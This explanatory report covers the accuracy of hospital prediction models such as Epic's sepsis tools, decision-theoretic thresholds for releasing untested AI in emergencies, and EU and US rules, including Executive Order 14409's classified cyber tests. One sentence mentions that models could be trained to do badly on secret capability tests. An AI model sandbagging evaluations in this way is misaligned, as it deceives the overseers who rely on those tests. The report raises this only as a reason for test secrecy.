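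A warning threshold chosen for ordinary patients can also produce a different share of correct warnings in a pandemic. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that 20.6 per cent of Covid-19 hospital stays involved a deterioration, compared with 4.2 per cent of others. Suppose a score flags half of the patients who will deteriorate and 9 per cent of those who will not. Among 1,000 ordinary patients, it flags 21 correctly and 86 wrongly, so about one warning in five is right. Among 1,000 Covid-19 patients, it flags 103 correctly and 71 wrongly, so about three in five are right, and a doctor should take its warnings much more seriously.

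Results also depend on whether researchers assess individual scores or whole hospital stays. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, examined more than 5 million scores for 13,737 patients. The deterioration index performed acceptably on individual scores but poorly on whole stays. It also performed worse for some groups, including American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

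Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, had bigger problems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment saves lives. In one test on about 38,000 admissions at Michigan, it detected a third of sepsis cases at the chosen threshold, and only 12 per cent of its warnings were right. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the independent tests of Epic's models. The table compares the pooled results with Epic's own and adds a later study of the revised sepsis model that Epic released in 2022.

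| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, 2018 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Sepsis, 2022 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The averages don't show how much accuracy varied between hospitals. Across nine hospitals in one study, the 2018 sepsis model scored between 0.54, barely better than guessing, and 0.72. Epic had reported results from only three sites. Hospitals that trusted Epic's figure for the Deterioration Index in 2020 were right about the tool's accuracy on average, but they had no independent evidence for it at the time.

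### The revised sepsis model

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2022 version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It beat the 2018 version at every site. The 2018 version used antibiotic orders as an input, a suspected weakness because doctors often order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The 2022 version remained nearly as accurate when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

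False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to detect 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients the newer model flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the older model. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. If every alert is counted, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis starting within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a few hours, which reduces the work but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

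The threshold needed to detect 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. All four hospital systems had adjusted the model to their own patients before using it, so the results do not show how it performs as the vendor supplies it. The study also left out between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

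### AI products with an Emergency Use Authorization

The AI tools that received an EUA were also mostly for spotting risk. In 2020 the FDA authorised CLEWICU, software that predicts which intensive care patients are about to develop breathing or circulation failure. Its maker, CLEW Medical, obtained ordinary clearance for it in early 2021. In March 2021 the FDA authorised the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, an armband that uses light sensors and machine learning to look for signs of infection in people without symptoms.

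The evidence for the armband included a hospital study of 467 people without symptoms, 69 of whom had the virus. The device flagged 98.6 per cent of the infected people and cleared 94.5 per cent of the others. These are good results, but about 15 per cent of the people in the study were infected and, as with the antibody tests, a larger share of alarms are false where infection is rarer. At a school or workplace entrance where 1 per cent of people are infected, about five out of six of the armband's alarms would be false. The FDA authorised the armband for screening but not as a replacement for a diagnostic test, which is a sensible limit given this error rate.

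### Have the faults of 2020 been repaired?

The problems with Epic's sepsis model have been only partly fixed. Independent researchers have confirmed that the new version's accuracy is close to what Epic reported. But their study appeared more than three years after the release, and by August 2025, 731 hospitals were already using the new model. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. These studies concern one company's hospital software, so they are a poor guide to AI devices in general.

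The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by mid-2026, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most went through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The maker compares the devices' intended use, technology and performance, but does not usually have to prove that patients do better with the new device.

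The FDA's 510(k) route would catch some of the faults of 2020. Roberts and colleagues note that a 510(k) application would fail without a threshold justified on separate data, which many of the Covid-19 papers lacked. But the route depends on a suitable earlier device, and there may be none for a new disease. A maker could then use the FDA's route for novel devices of low or moderate risk, or seek an emergency use authorisation.

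Regulators have made more progress on updates. Since 2022, American law has let the maker of a device submit a plan describing future changes and how the maker will check them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This suits AI models that need adjusting as patients or treatments change, as the Covid-19 models did.

Monitoring after release is less settled. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Congress later told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers for this. Others want less oversight, and officials had considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review.

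The FDA does not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In March 2026 it gave "breakthrough" status to an app for patients made by a company called RecovryAI. That status offers closer contact with reviewers and faster review, but does not permit sale. Generative models can invent facts and behave differently in different settings, and some people have suggested regulating them more like health care providers than like devices. If a hospital wanted to use such a system with patients in a new outbreak, its maker would have no authorised generative product to compare it with.

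## How much evidence should be required when delay costs lives?

Hospitals took a risk when they used untested prediction software on Covid-19 patients, but refusing to use it would also have been a risk, because the software might have saved lives. Decision theory, the study of choices with uncertain results, can be used to compare these risks.

### The release threshold

Suppose a tool either works or fails. If it works, it saves B lives a week. If it fails, it costs H lives a week, for example because staff follow its bad advice. Let p be the probability that it works. Releasing the tool then saves, on average, pB − (1 − p)H lives a week. This beats doing nothing when

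p > H / (B + H)

The release threshold is the probability of working above which a tool's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. If a failing tool does as much harm as a working one does good, the threshold is one half. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is one tenth, so releasing a tool that will probably fail can still be the better choice. Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat someone who may not have the disease, and Pauker and Kassirer worked out thresholds for these decisions in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

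### An AI triage tool in a 20-week epidemic

Suppose an AI tool ranks patients arriving at hospital by how urgently they need care. In an epidemic that will last 20 weeks, it would save 100 lives a week if it works and cause 40 extra deaths a week if it doesn't. Releasing it would save lives on average if p, the probability that it works, is above the release threshold of 40/140, or 0.286. Early tests suggest that p is 0.4.

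Suppose an AI tool has a 40 per cent chance of saving 100 lives a week and a 60 per cent chance of causing 40 extra deaths a week, in an epidemic that lasts 20 weeks. If the health authority releases the tool and never checks it, it saves an average of 16 lives a week (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 40), or 320 over the epidemic. If the authority first runs a four-week trial and releases the tool only if it works, it has a 40 per cent chance of saving 100 lives a week for the remaining 16 weeks, an average of 640. If it releases the tool at once, runs the trial at the same time and withdraws the tool if it fails, it saves an average of 64 more lives in the first four weeks, for a total of 704.

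| Choice | Average lives saved, p = 0.4 | Average lives saved, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Release without checking | 320 | −240 |
| Four-week trial, then release if it works | 640 | 320 |
| Release with a trial alongside, withdraw if it fails | 704 | 272 |

When p is 0.2, early use leads to 12 more deaths a week on average, so waiting for the trial is best. The two choices that include a trial differ only in what happens during those four weeks, so the release threshold determines which is better. The trial is worth running at both values of p.

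Sometimes an authority cannot release a tool and run a trial of it at the same time, perhaps because no hospital would agree to go without a tool that others already have. It must then either run the trial first or release the tool without checking it. In the example, waiting for the trial is better unless p is above two-thirds.

The opposite problem arises when nobody can learn about a tool without using it widely. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses the same threshold, expressed as the chance that AI proves harmful. He shows that early adoption can be worthwhile even when it does harm on average at first, provided that real use reveals the harm and people can then stop. If the triage authority could learn only by releasing the tool, early release would save 272 lives at p = 0.2, whereas never releasing it would save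 none. The threshold would fall from 0.286 to about 0.07.

### Late withdrawal and slow trials

The example assumes that B and H stay the same every week, although epidemics rise and fall. If cases doubled during the trial, both numbers would double. The threshold would not change, but a wrong choice would lead to twice as many avoidable deaths. The example also assumes that the trial is always right, and it ignores the hospitals that must go without the tool to provide a comparison. The most important assumption is that the authority withdraws a failed tool immediately.

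If the authority never withdrew a tool that failed its trial, releasing the tool with a trial would save only 320 lives at p = 0.4, the same as releasing it without one. Each week that the authority takes to withdraw a failed tool reduces the expected number of lives saved by 24 (0.6 × 40), so the 64 lives gained by releasing early would be lost in less than three weeks. Waiting for the trial is also better if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the authority will leave a failed tool in use until the epidemic ends.

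A slow trial does the same damage. If early release stretched the trial from four weeks to seven, the average would fall from 704 to 632, which is worse than waiting. Early access to convalescent plasma slowed the American trials.

After conditional approval, companies may also hold back bad results to postpone a drug's withdrawal, according to research cited in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that nine of 46 cancer uses that moved from conditional to final approval had no statistically significant evidence of benefit in the medical literature. The FDA now requires companies to start the confirmatory trial before it grants conditional approval.

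### Error rates matched to the disease

Drug trials are conventionally designed so that a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing and a useful one about 80 per cent. If the triage trial had these error rates, running it before release would save about 502 lives at p = 0.4, compared with 640 for a perfect trial. This is 138 fewer, of which 128 are due to rejecting a working tool and only about 10 to releasing a failing one. If the authority accepted weaker results from the same number of patients, a failing tool could pass 11 per cent of the time and a working one 94 per cent, and the trial would save about 560 lives.

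Montazerhodjat and Lo made a calculation of this kind for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They scored each disease's severity from 0 to 1, using figures on death and disability, and used this score as the harm per patient from rejecting an effective drug. They set the harm per patient from approving an ineffective drug at 0.07, their estimate of the harm done by medical treatment. They assumed that each drug had an even chance of working, and they counted the harm to patients in the trial and the harm to everyone else from delay.

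For pancreatic cancer, with a severity of 0.71, they found that regulators should accept a 27.9 per cent chance of a useless drug passing, over ten times the usual figure. The chance was 6 per cent for influenza, the closest disease on the list to Covid-19. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, it was 1.2 per cent, which is stricter than current practice. The version they published with Leah Isakov in 2019 gives similar results, with ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. With the same costs, the release threshold is 9 per cent for a pancreatic cancer drug and 58 per cent for a prostate cancer drug.

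These figures probably favour new drugs for severe diseases too much, because the calculation counts the whole burden of a disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug, and few drugs remove all of it. Commentators can also quote only part of the result. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the advocacy outlet FEE, discussed the study under a subtitle calling the FDA "far too conservative". The study supports this criticism for pancreatic cancer but finds the opposite for diabetes and prostate cancer.

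### Choosing the treatment that did better

*Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (Manski and Tetenov, 2020), written in the first months of Covid-19, questioned whether doctors should wait for statistical significance. In a Chinese trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir, 19 of 99 patients given the drugs died, compared with 25 of 100 given standard care. The trial's researchers concluded that there was no benefit, because the difference could easily have been due to chance. Manski and Tetenov proposed that doctors instead choose whichever treatment did better in the trial.

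Manski and Tetenov compared the two approaches by regret, which is the probability of choosing the worse treatment multiplied by the harm that choice does. With 100 patients in each group, relying on statistical significance could lead to up to 7.1 extra deaths per 100 patients, averaged over possible trial results. Choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial could lead to up to 1.2. The conventional test would need about 4,000 patients in each group to do as well. Choosing the better performer amounts to a release threshold of one half for doctors with no prior reason to favour either treatment. They think this is fair when standard care is unproven, as it was for Covid-19.

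A much larger trial, reported in Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020), *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, then compared the same drugs with usual care in British hospitals. According to *Antiviral Therapeutic Approaches for SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, the trial included 5,040 patients, and the risk of death with the drugs was 1.03 times the risk without them (range 0.91 to 1.17). Doctors who had followed Manski and Tetenov's proposal would have chosen drugs that did not help. One bad choice does not refute a method meant to do well on average, and this one would probably have caused few deaths. But if every British hospital had given the drugs to all its COVID-19 patients, RECOVERY could not have shown that they were ineffective.

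Manski and Tetenov recommend their approach only for carefully chosen treatments, tested without financial conflicts of interest, in trials that report every outcome that matters to patients. The early AI models for Covid-19 rarely came with evidence of that quality.

### Releasing a tool to some patients

When an authority has no credible value for p, Manski (2007) proposes in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* that it give a new treatment to only some patients, choosing the share that minimises the largest possible regret. In his example, an imaginary epidemic, one of two treatments saves everybody and the other saves nobody. The whole population may die if a planner gives everyone the same treatment, but giving each treatment to half the population ensures that half survive.

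In terms of B and H, Manski's formula gives the new tool to a share of patients equal to

B / (B + H)

For the triage tool, this share is 100/140, or 71 per cent. The authority then loses at most about 29 lives a week compared with the best choice in hindsight, whereas it could lose 100 by withholding a working tool or 40 by giving a failing one to everybody.

The remaining 29 per cent of patients can serve as the comparison group if the authority chooses them at random. Partial release with a four-week trial would save an average of 686 lives at p = 0.4 and 286 at p = 0.2. Both figures fall between those for full release and waiting, so partial release is a sensible choice for an authority that does not know whether p is above or below the threshold.

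The share of patients given the new drug changes as evidence arrives. In another of Manski's illustrations, patients on an existing treatment live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years, and nobody knows anything about the new drug. At first, 30 per cent of patients get the new drug. As the first patients' survival becomes known, the share for each new year's patients changes to 28, 35, 50 and 98 per cent, and finally 100 per cent. Manski suggests the FDA could put this into practice by licensing a company to sell a limited quantity for a limited time while the final trials continue, with an expert board advising on the limit.

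A writer at Healthcare Economist, a health economics blog, objected that it is hard to justify limiting a beneficial drug, and asked why anyone should sell a potentially harmful one. But when the authority sets the limit, it does not yet know which kind of drug it has. The writer's stronger objection is that Manski also wants longer trials, which would make drugs more expensive to develop, and that his paper does not examine how his scheme would affect the invention of new ones.

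### Trials that have to finish before the epidemic does

In an outbreak, a trial can run out of patients. *Performance of different clinical trial designs to evaluate treatments during an epidemic* (Brueckner, Titman and colleagues, 2018) reports that most trials planned during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 reached no conclusion before the epidemic ended. FDA's *Impact Story* describes one that could not give a firm answer about any treatment because new cases became scarce. If the triage authority waited for a trial that never finished, it would save nobody, whereas releasing the tool at p = 0.4 would save 320 lives on average.

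Brueckner and colleagues simulated different trial designs using data from the epidemic. Trials with frequent analyses and the option to stop early did better than trials with a single analysis at the end. *Evaluation by simulation of clinical trial designs for evaluation of treatment* recommends a similar design, with an untreated comparison group, for the start of an outbreak.

In *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020) estimated how quickly different trial designs could lead to a licence for a vaccine that prevented half of infections. They expected a conventional trial starting on 1 August 2020 to lead to a licence after 476 days, compared with 246 to 306 days for a trial with regular early checks and 221 to 311 days for a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Under favourable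 assumptions, including a set-up time of 30 days, the challenge trial would save a month over the next best design and prevent about 1.1 million infections and 8,000 deaths in the United States.

The FDA authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, sooner than predicted for any of these designs. The vaccine was much more effective than Berry and colleagues had assumed. They had also allowed 120 days for preparing and reviewing an application, but the FDA decided on this one in three weeks. The months spent on preparation and review can therefore matter as much as the design of the trial.

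### Who supplies the numbers?

The developer of an AI system will often supply the estimates of p, B and H, and profits if they favour early release. Epic's own accuracy figures for its 2018 sepsis model were well above those from independent tests. A certifier can calculate how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the decision. At p = 0.4, releasing the triage tool without checks still beats doing nothing unless B is below 60 or H is above 67. If the certifier cannot rule out errors of that size, it should wait for the trial.

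A certifier can also ignore the developer's p and start from the record of similar tools. Only about 5 per cent of the Covid-19 entries that Wynants and colleagues assessed were at low risk of bias. Although this is not the share of models that worked, it is a reasonable cautious guess at p for a tool with no independent evidence. At p = 0.05, releasing the triage tool with a trial alongside would lose an average of 52 lives, while waiting for the trial would save 80.

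The standard of evidence also affects which products developers submit. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) analyses tests in which the applicant has a financial stake, and assumes final-stage drug trials cost $50 million. If a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, a company that knows its drug is useless profits on average only if approval is worth more than $2 billion. If the chance is 25 per cent, approval only has to be worth more than $200 million. A looser standard therefore attracts worse products and lowers p. The problem could be more serious for AI if testing is cheap. If a test cost $1 million and a useless product had a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, submitting it would be profitable on average if approval were worth more than $40 million. The model leaves out lawsuits, cautious insurers and damage to reputation, all of which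 discourage bad applications.

Developers could at least commit to their estimates before they see the results. The FDA published draft guidance in 2026 on Bayesian trials, in which researchers combine new data with a stated prior estimate. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA asks for more thorough evaluation of the trial design beforehand and an analysis that others can reproduce.

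Research on AI release has not solved this problem. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models how long a developer should hold back a new AI system, whose capabilities it estimates by having a panel of language models judge benchmark results. It finds that a limited delay is best only within a certain range of delay costs, then uses a cost chosen from inside that range. The model can show how the best length of delay depends on the cost of delay, but it cannot be used to estimate that cost.

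### One fault in every hospital

A rare disaster is easy to miss in an average. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the triage tool has a hidden fault that would kill 5,000 people in its first week of use across all hospitals, and that a small trial would expose the fault with little harm. The value of immediate release then falls from 704 lives to 604, below the 640 for waiting. Waiting would be better if the chance were above about 1.3 per cent, and a certifier would struggle to rule out such a small chance in a few days.

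Releasing the tool in stages recovers most of the loss. If only a tenth of hospitals start in the first week, and the developer repairs the fault before the rest join, the average is about 680 lives. But this helps only if the fault becomes apparent quickly. The developers of the NHS and Japanese tracing apps took weeks or months to correct faults in their apps. Hospitals could also use several unrelated tools, so that one fault would not affect every hospital. Gans explores the case for more diverse AI designs.

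### Harm that nobody can undo

A hospital can switch off a triage tool but cannot recall leaked patient records. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that some industries cannot stop using after it proves harmful, and finds that society should adopt it gradually. Companies adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the harm, so it may help to ban it at first in the industries where it could do the most damage. If harm grows with the technology's power, it can be best to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

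Acemoglu and Lensman are more cautious than Gans partly because they assume that people learn about a technology's danger over time, whether or not anyone uses it. Gans assumes that they learn only from use, although he also favours some caution when adoption is irreversible. An official choosing between the two approaches should therefore ask what they would learn during a delay, since waiting four weeks is useful if a trial result is due but not if nobody is testing the tool.

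Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend a cap on how far a company can expand its use of a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. In their model, this gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But the regulator must be able to see how widely people are using the technology and enforce the cap, which it cannot do once a model's files are public.

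Delay can also hold up defenders more than attackers. If a government withholds an AI system that could help defend a power grid, attackers may obtain a similar one elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a release in which selected defenders receive an AI model before the public does, and allows for others finding a substitute in the meantime. The strength of this argument depends on whether the defenders can keep the model from leaking.

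### Rights and fairness

Some people object to adding up lives at all. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that it is hard to weigh small benefits for many people against devastating harm to a few. A triage tool that saves 100 lives a week overall could still cause extra deaths among patients of one ethnic group, and this would not show up in the total. Epic's deterioration index, for example, performed worse for some groups. A certifier can estimate B, H and p separately for each group and refuse to release the tool for any group that falls below its own threshold. This requires enough data on small groups, which early trials often lack.

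Privacy is harder to include in this calculation. It makes more sense to decide first which designs respect people's rights, and compare lives saved only among those, than to give privacy a value and subtract it from the lives saved. Many people would say that a right that can be traded off in that way is no longer a right. Suppose a version of the triage tool that protects patients' records saves 80 lives a week instead of 100 when it works. Releasing it with a trial alongside would save an average of 544 lives at p = 0.4, 160 fewer than the other version. The calculation cannot settle whether privacy justifies that loss, but it stops officials from ignoring it. The proportionality test in European data protection law already requires a comparison of this sort. Other rights, such as the right not to be tortured, cannot be weighed against other goals at all.

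Consent is also difficult, because a patient can refuse an unproven drug but may never learn that software has moved them down a queue. Hospitals could tell patients about the tool and let a nurse assess anyone who refuses it. Patients who refuse would make a poor comparison group because they may differ from those who accept, so the authority would still need to choose at random which hospitals start using the tool first.

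## What does the law now allow for AI in an emergency?

The calculations for the triage tool assumed that an authority could release a tool early, test it and withdraw it if it failed. National authorities in the EU have a version of this power for some AI systems. American law has no general equivalent, because a US company does not normally need permission to release an AI system. The most important American measures of 2026 were attempts to hold back new models.

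### Article 46 of the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run power supplies, screen job applicants or sort emergency patients. Their makers must complete a conformity assessment before sale. Article 46 allows exceptions to this requirement.

Under paragraph 1, a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, may authorise a specific high-risk system before its assessment is complete if someone submits a justified request. The authority needs "exceptional reasons" of public security, human life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets. An epidemic or an attack on a power grid could qualify, even if the government has not declared an emergency. The authorisation is valid only in that country and for a limited period while the assessment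 continues. The article sets no maximum period, but the assessment must finish "without undue delay".

Article 46 defers the full assessment but keeps the requirements. Under paragraph 3, the authority may authorise a system only if it concludes, without that assessment, that the system already complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. These cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

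This could rule out a release that would save lives. When the triage tool had a 40 per cent chance of working, the best choice was to release it with a trial alongside. The FDA could allow that under an EUA if it judged that the tool "may be effective" and that the other conditions were met. An EU authority would have to conclude that the tool's accuracy was already appropriate, which is hard to do honestly when the tool will probably fail. However, the Act does not require proof that patients do better, so a tool with well-documented accuracy could comply even if nobody knew whether it saved lives. The FDA, by contrast, must weigh a product's benefits against its risks.

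For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including emergency triage, the developer normally assesses conformity through an internal check. Few developers of these systems are likely to ask for a derogation under Article 46, because a public authority would then judge what they could have judged themselves. The article matters more for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, which may need assessment by an outside notified body.

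Police and disaster agencies have more freedom. Under paragraph 2, they may start using a high-risk system without authorisation for urgent and exceptional reasons of public security, or when there is a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or physical safety. They must request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. But if police urgently start using live facial recognition in public places without authorisation, they must request it within 24 hours.

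If the authority refuses, the agency must stop using the system at once and discard all the results. This cannot reverse everything done in the meantime, such as a search of someone's home.

Other governments can object only after the authorisation. The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, though it may leave out sensitive details of police operations. If nobody objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified. If another country objects, or the Commission thinks that the authorisation breaks EU law, the Commission consults the country concerned and the companies involved, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If it is not, the national authority must withdraw it. This review does not delay an urgent tool, because it follows the release. But the article sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and does not suspend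 use in the meantime, so a short emergency could end before the Commission rules.

Under paragraph 7, the exceptions for AI in some regulated products, including medical devices, are those in the products' own laws. Article 59 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a national authority allow a device that has not completed conformity assessment if its use is in the interest of public health or patient safety. In exceptional cases, the Commission can extend the permission to the whole EU. The authority does not have to conclude that the device already meets every requirement, so a triage tool sold as a medical device could reach hospitals on weaker evidence than one the regulation does not cover.

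### When the EU rules start

Article 46 has little practical use yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the requirements it depends on. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending text that negotiators agreed in May, attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national arrangements. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Until December 2027, a developer can offer a stand-alone system in an emergency without showing that it meets the requirements, though data protection law and product laws still apply.

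The EU passed emergency rules for other products in 2024, after the shortages of protective equipment in the pandemic. These rules, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act and two companion laws, have applied since 29 May 2026. Once the Council of the EU activates an emergency mode, national authorities can authorise goods such as protective equipment and machinery without the usual check by a notified body, if the maker shows that the goods meet the essential requirements. The Commission can then extend one country's authorisation to the whole EU, and notified bodies must prioritise goods needed in the emergency.

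Like Article 46, these laws keep the requirements and relax the procedure. But their companion laws did not amend the AI Act. In an emergency, a mask authorised in Portugal could be sold in Poland, while the maker of a stand-alone AI system would need a separate authorisation in each country.

### Executive Order 14409

American policy changed because of Mythos, a model announced in April 2026 by Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. Anthropic said the model was exceptionally capable at cybersecurity tasks, which made it useful to attackers as well as defenders. President Trump was due to sign an order on the subject in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. That draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, while the version he signed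 on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

The text of Executive Order 14409 appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Agencies build a classified set of tests for how well AI models can carry out or help with cyberattacks and defence.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
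3. Developers who choose to take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end with a release to selected organisations, which puts defenders first, and the public may wait longer. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

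The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or a triage tool that gave bad advice, would fall outside it unless it also crossed the cyber threshold. The government learns about models through the order, but the order does not describe any certification that a model has passed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress in July, identifies other gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and the review could be too short to reveal the risks. The order also leaves the funding of some of the new work unclear. Collecting details of the most powerful models in government systems also creates a security risk, because attackers could target them in one place.

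### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, but the White House then declined to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. On 4 August officials reviewed it with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, the source of the word "baffling", objected to regulating such an important technology through rules that were both secret and voluntary.

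The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because developers or hostile governments that knew exactly what the tests measured could train models to do badly on them, or look for dangerous abilities that the tests missed. But this does not justify concealing the procedure, such as who decides, on what grounds, and what a developer can do if it disagrees.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government offices on 1 September. It explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that it also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration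 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter and its attached list of documents. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another was a draft of the executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 were messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, that named the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

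The government withheld the framework under exemptions for national security secrets, cybersecurity information and confidential advice. In August, however, the press had reported that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it later, or the report may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's use of these exemptions in the documents it reviewed for its early November report.

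Even without their contents, the 28 messages show that the government was approving partners before it had finished the framework, because the earliest is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework's own date. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists other matters that were still unclear in October, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The question about sharing would matter to any country that wanted to test an American model before relying on it in an emergency.

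### Does it work as a licence?

Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), published two days after the signing, concluded that the clause ruled out an "FDA for AI" but that the classified tests laid the foundation for one.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, but these removed the models from public use. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

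On 26 June OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, and the model came out the next day, 13 days after the limited release.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licence, because every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses a request. The Center, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and objects mainly to the lack of rules. In theory, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model during an election campaign and deny it to the other, or delay a company's product while letting a rival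 release its own. The Foundation for American Innovation is a think tank with very different politics, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the arrangement in June as a "de facto involuntary" system of approval.

The argument is convincing about the government's power but less so about the framework. Both episodes took place before the framework was finished, so they show what officials could achieve without it, using export controls and a phone call. OpenAI might also have agreed to a short delay without any threat, to protect its reputation or get help with security. Nobody has reported the government using the finished framework to refuse a release, but outsiders cannot read the framework, so they would find it hard to tell if this had happened.

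A true licensing system would at least protect applicants better. A company that applies for a drug approval knows the legal standard and can challenge a refusal in court, whereas an AI developer that receives an informal request to wait has no decision to appeal.

The White House has continued to prefer cooperation to regulation. On 29 September it issued another order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and announced an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the announcement to promote working with the companies instead of regulating them. By early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (*The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An external auditor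 can give the public evidence that a classified review cannot, but only if it may publish its findings. A developer that chooses its own auditor also has a reason to choose a lenient one.

### Waivers for federal agencies

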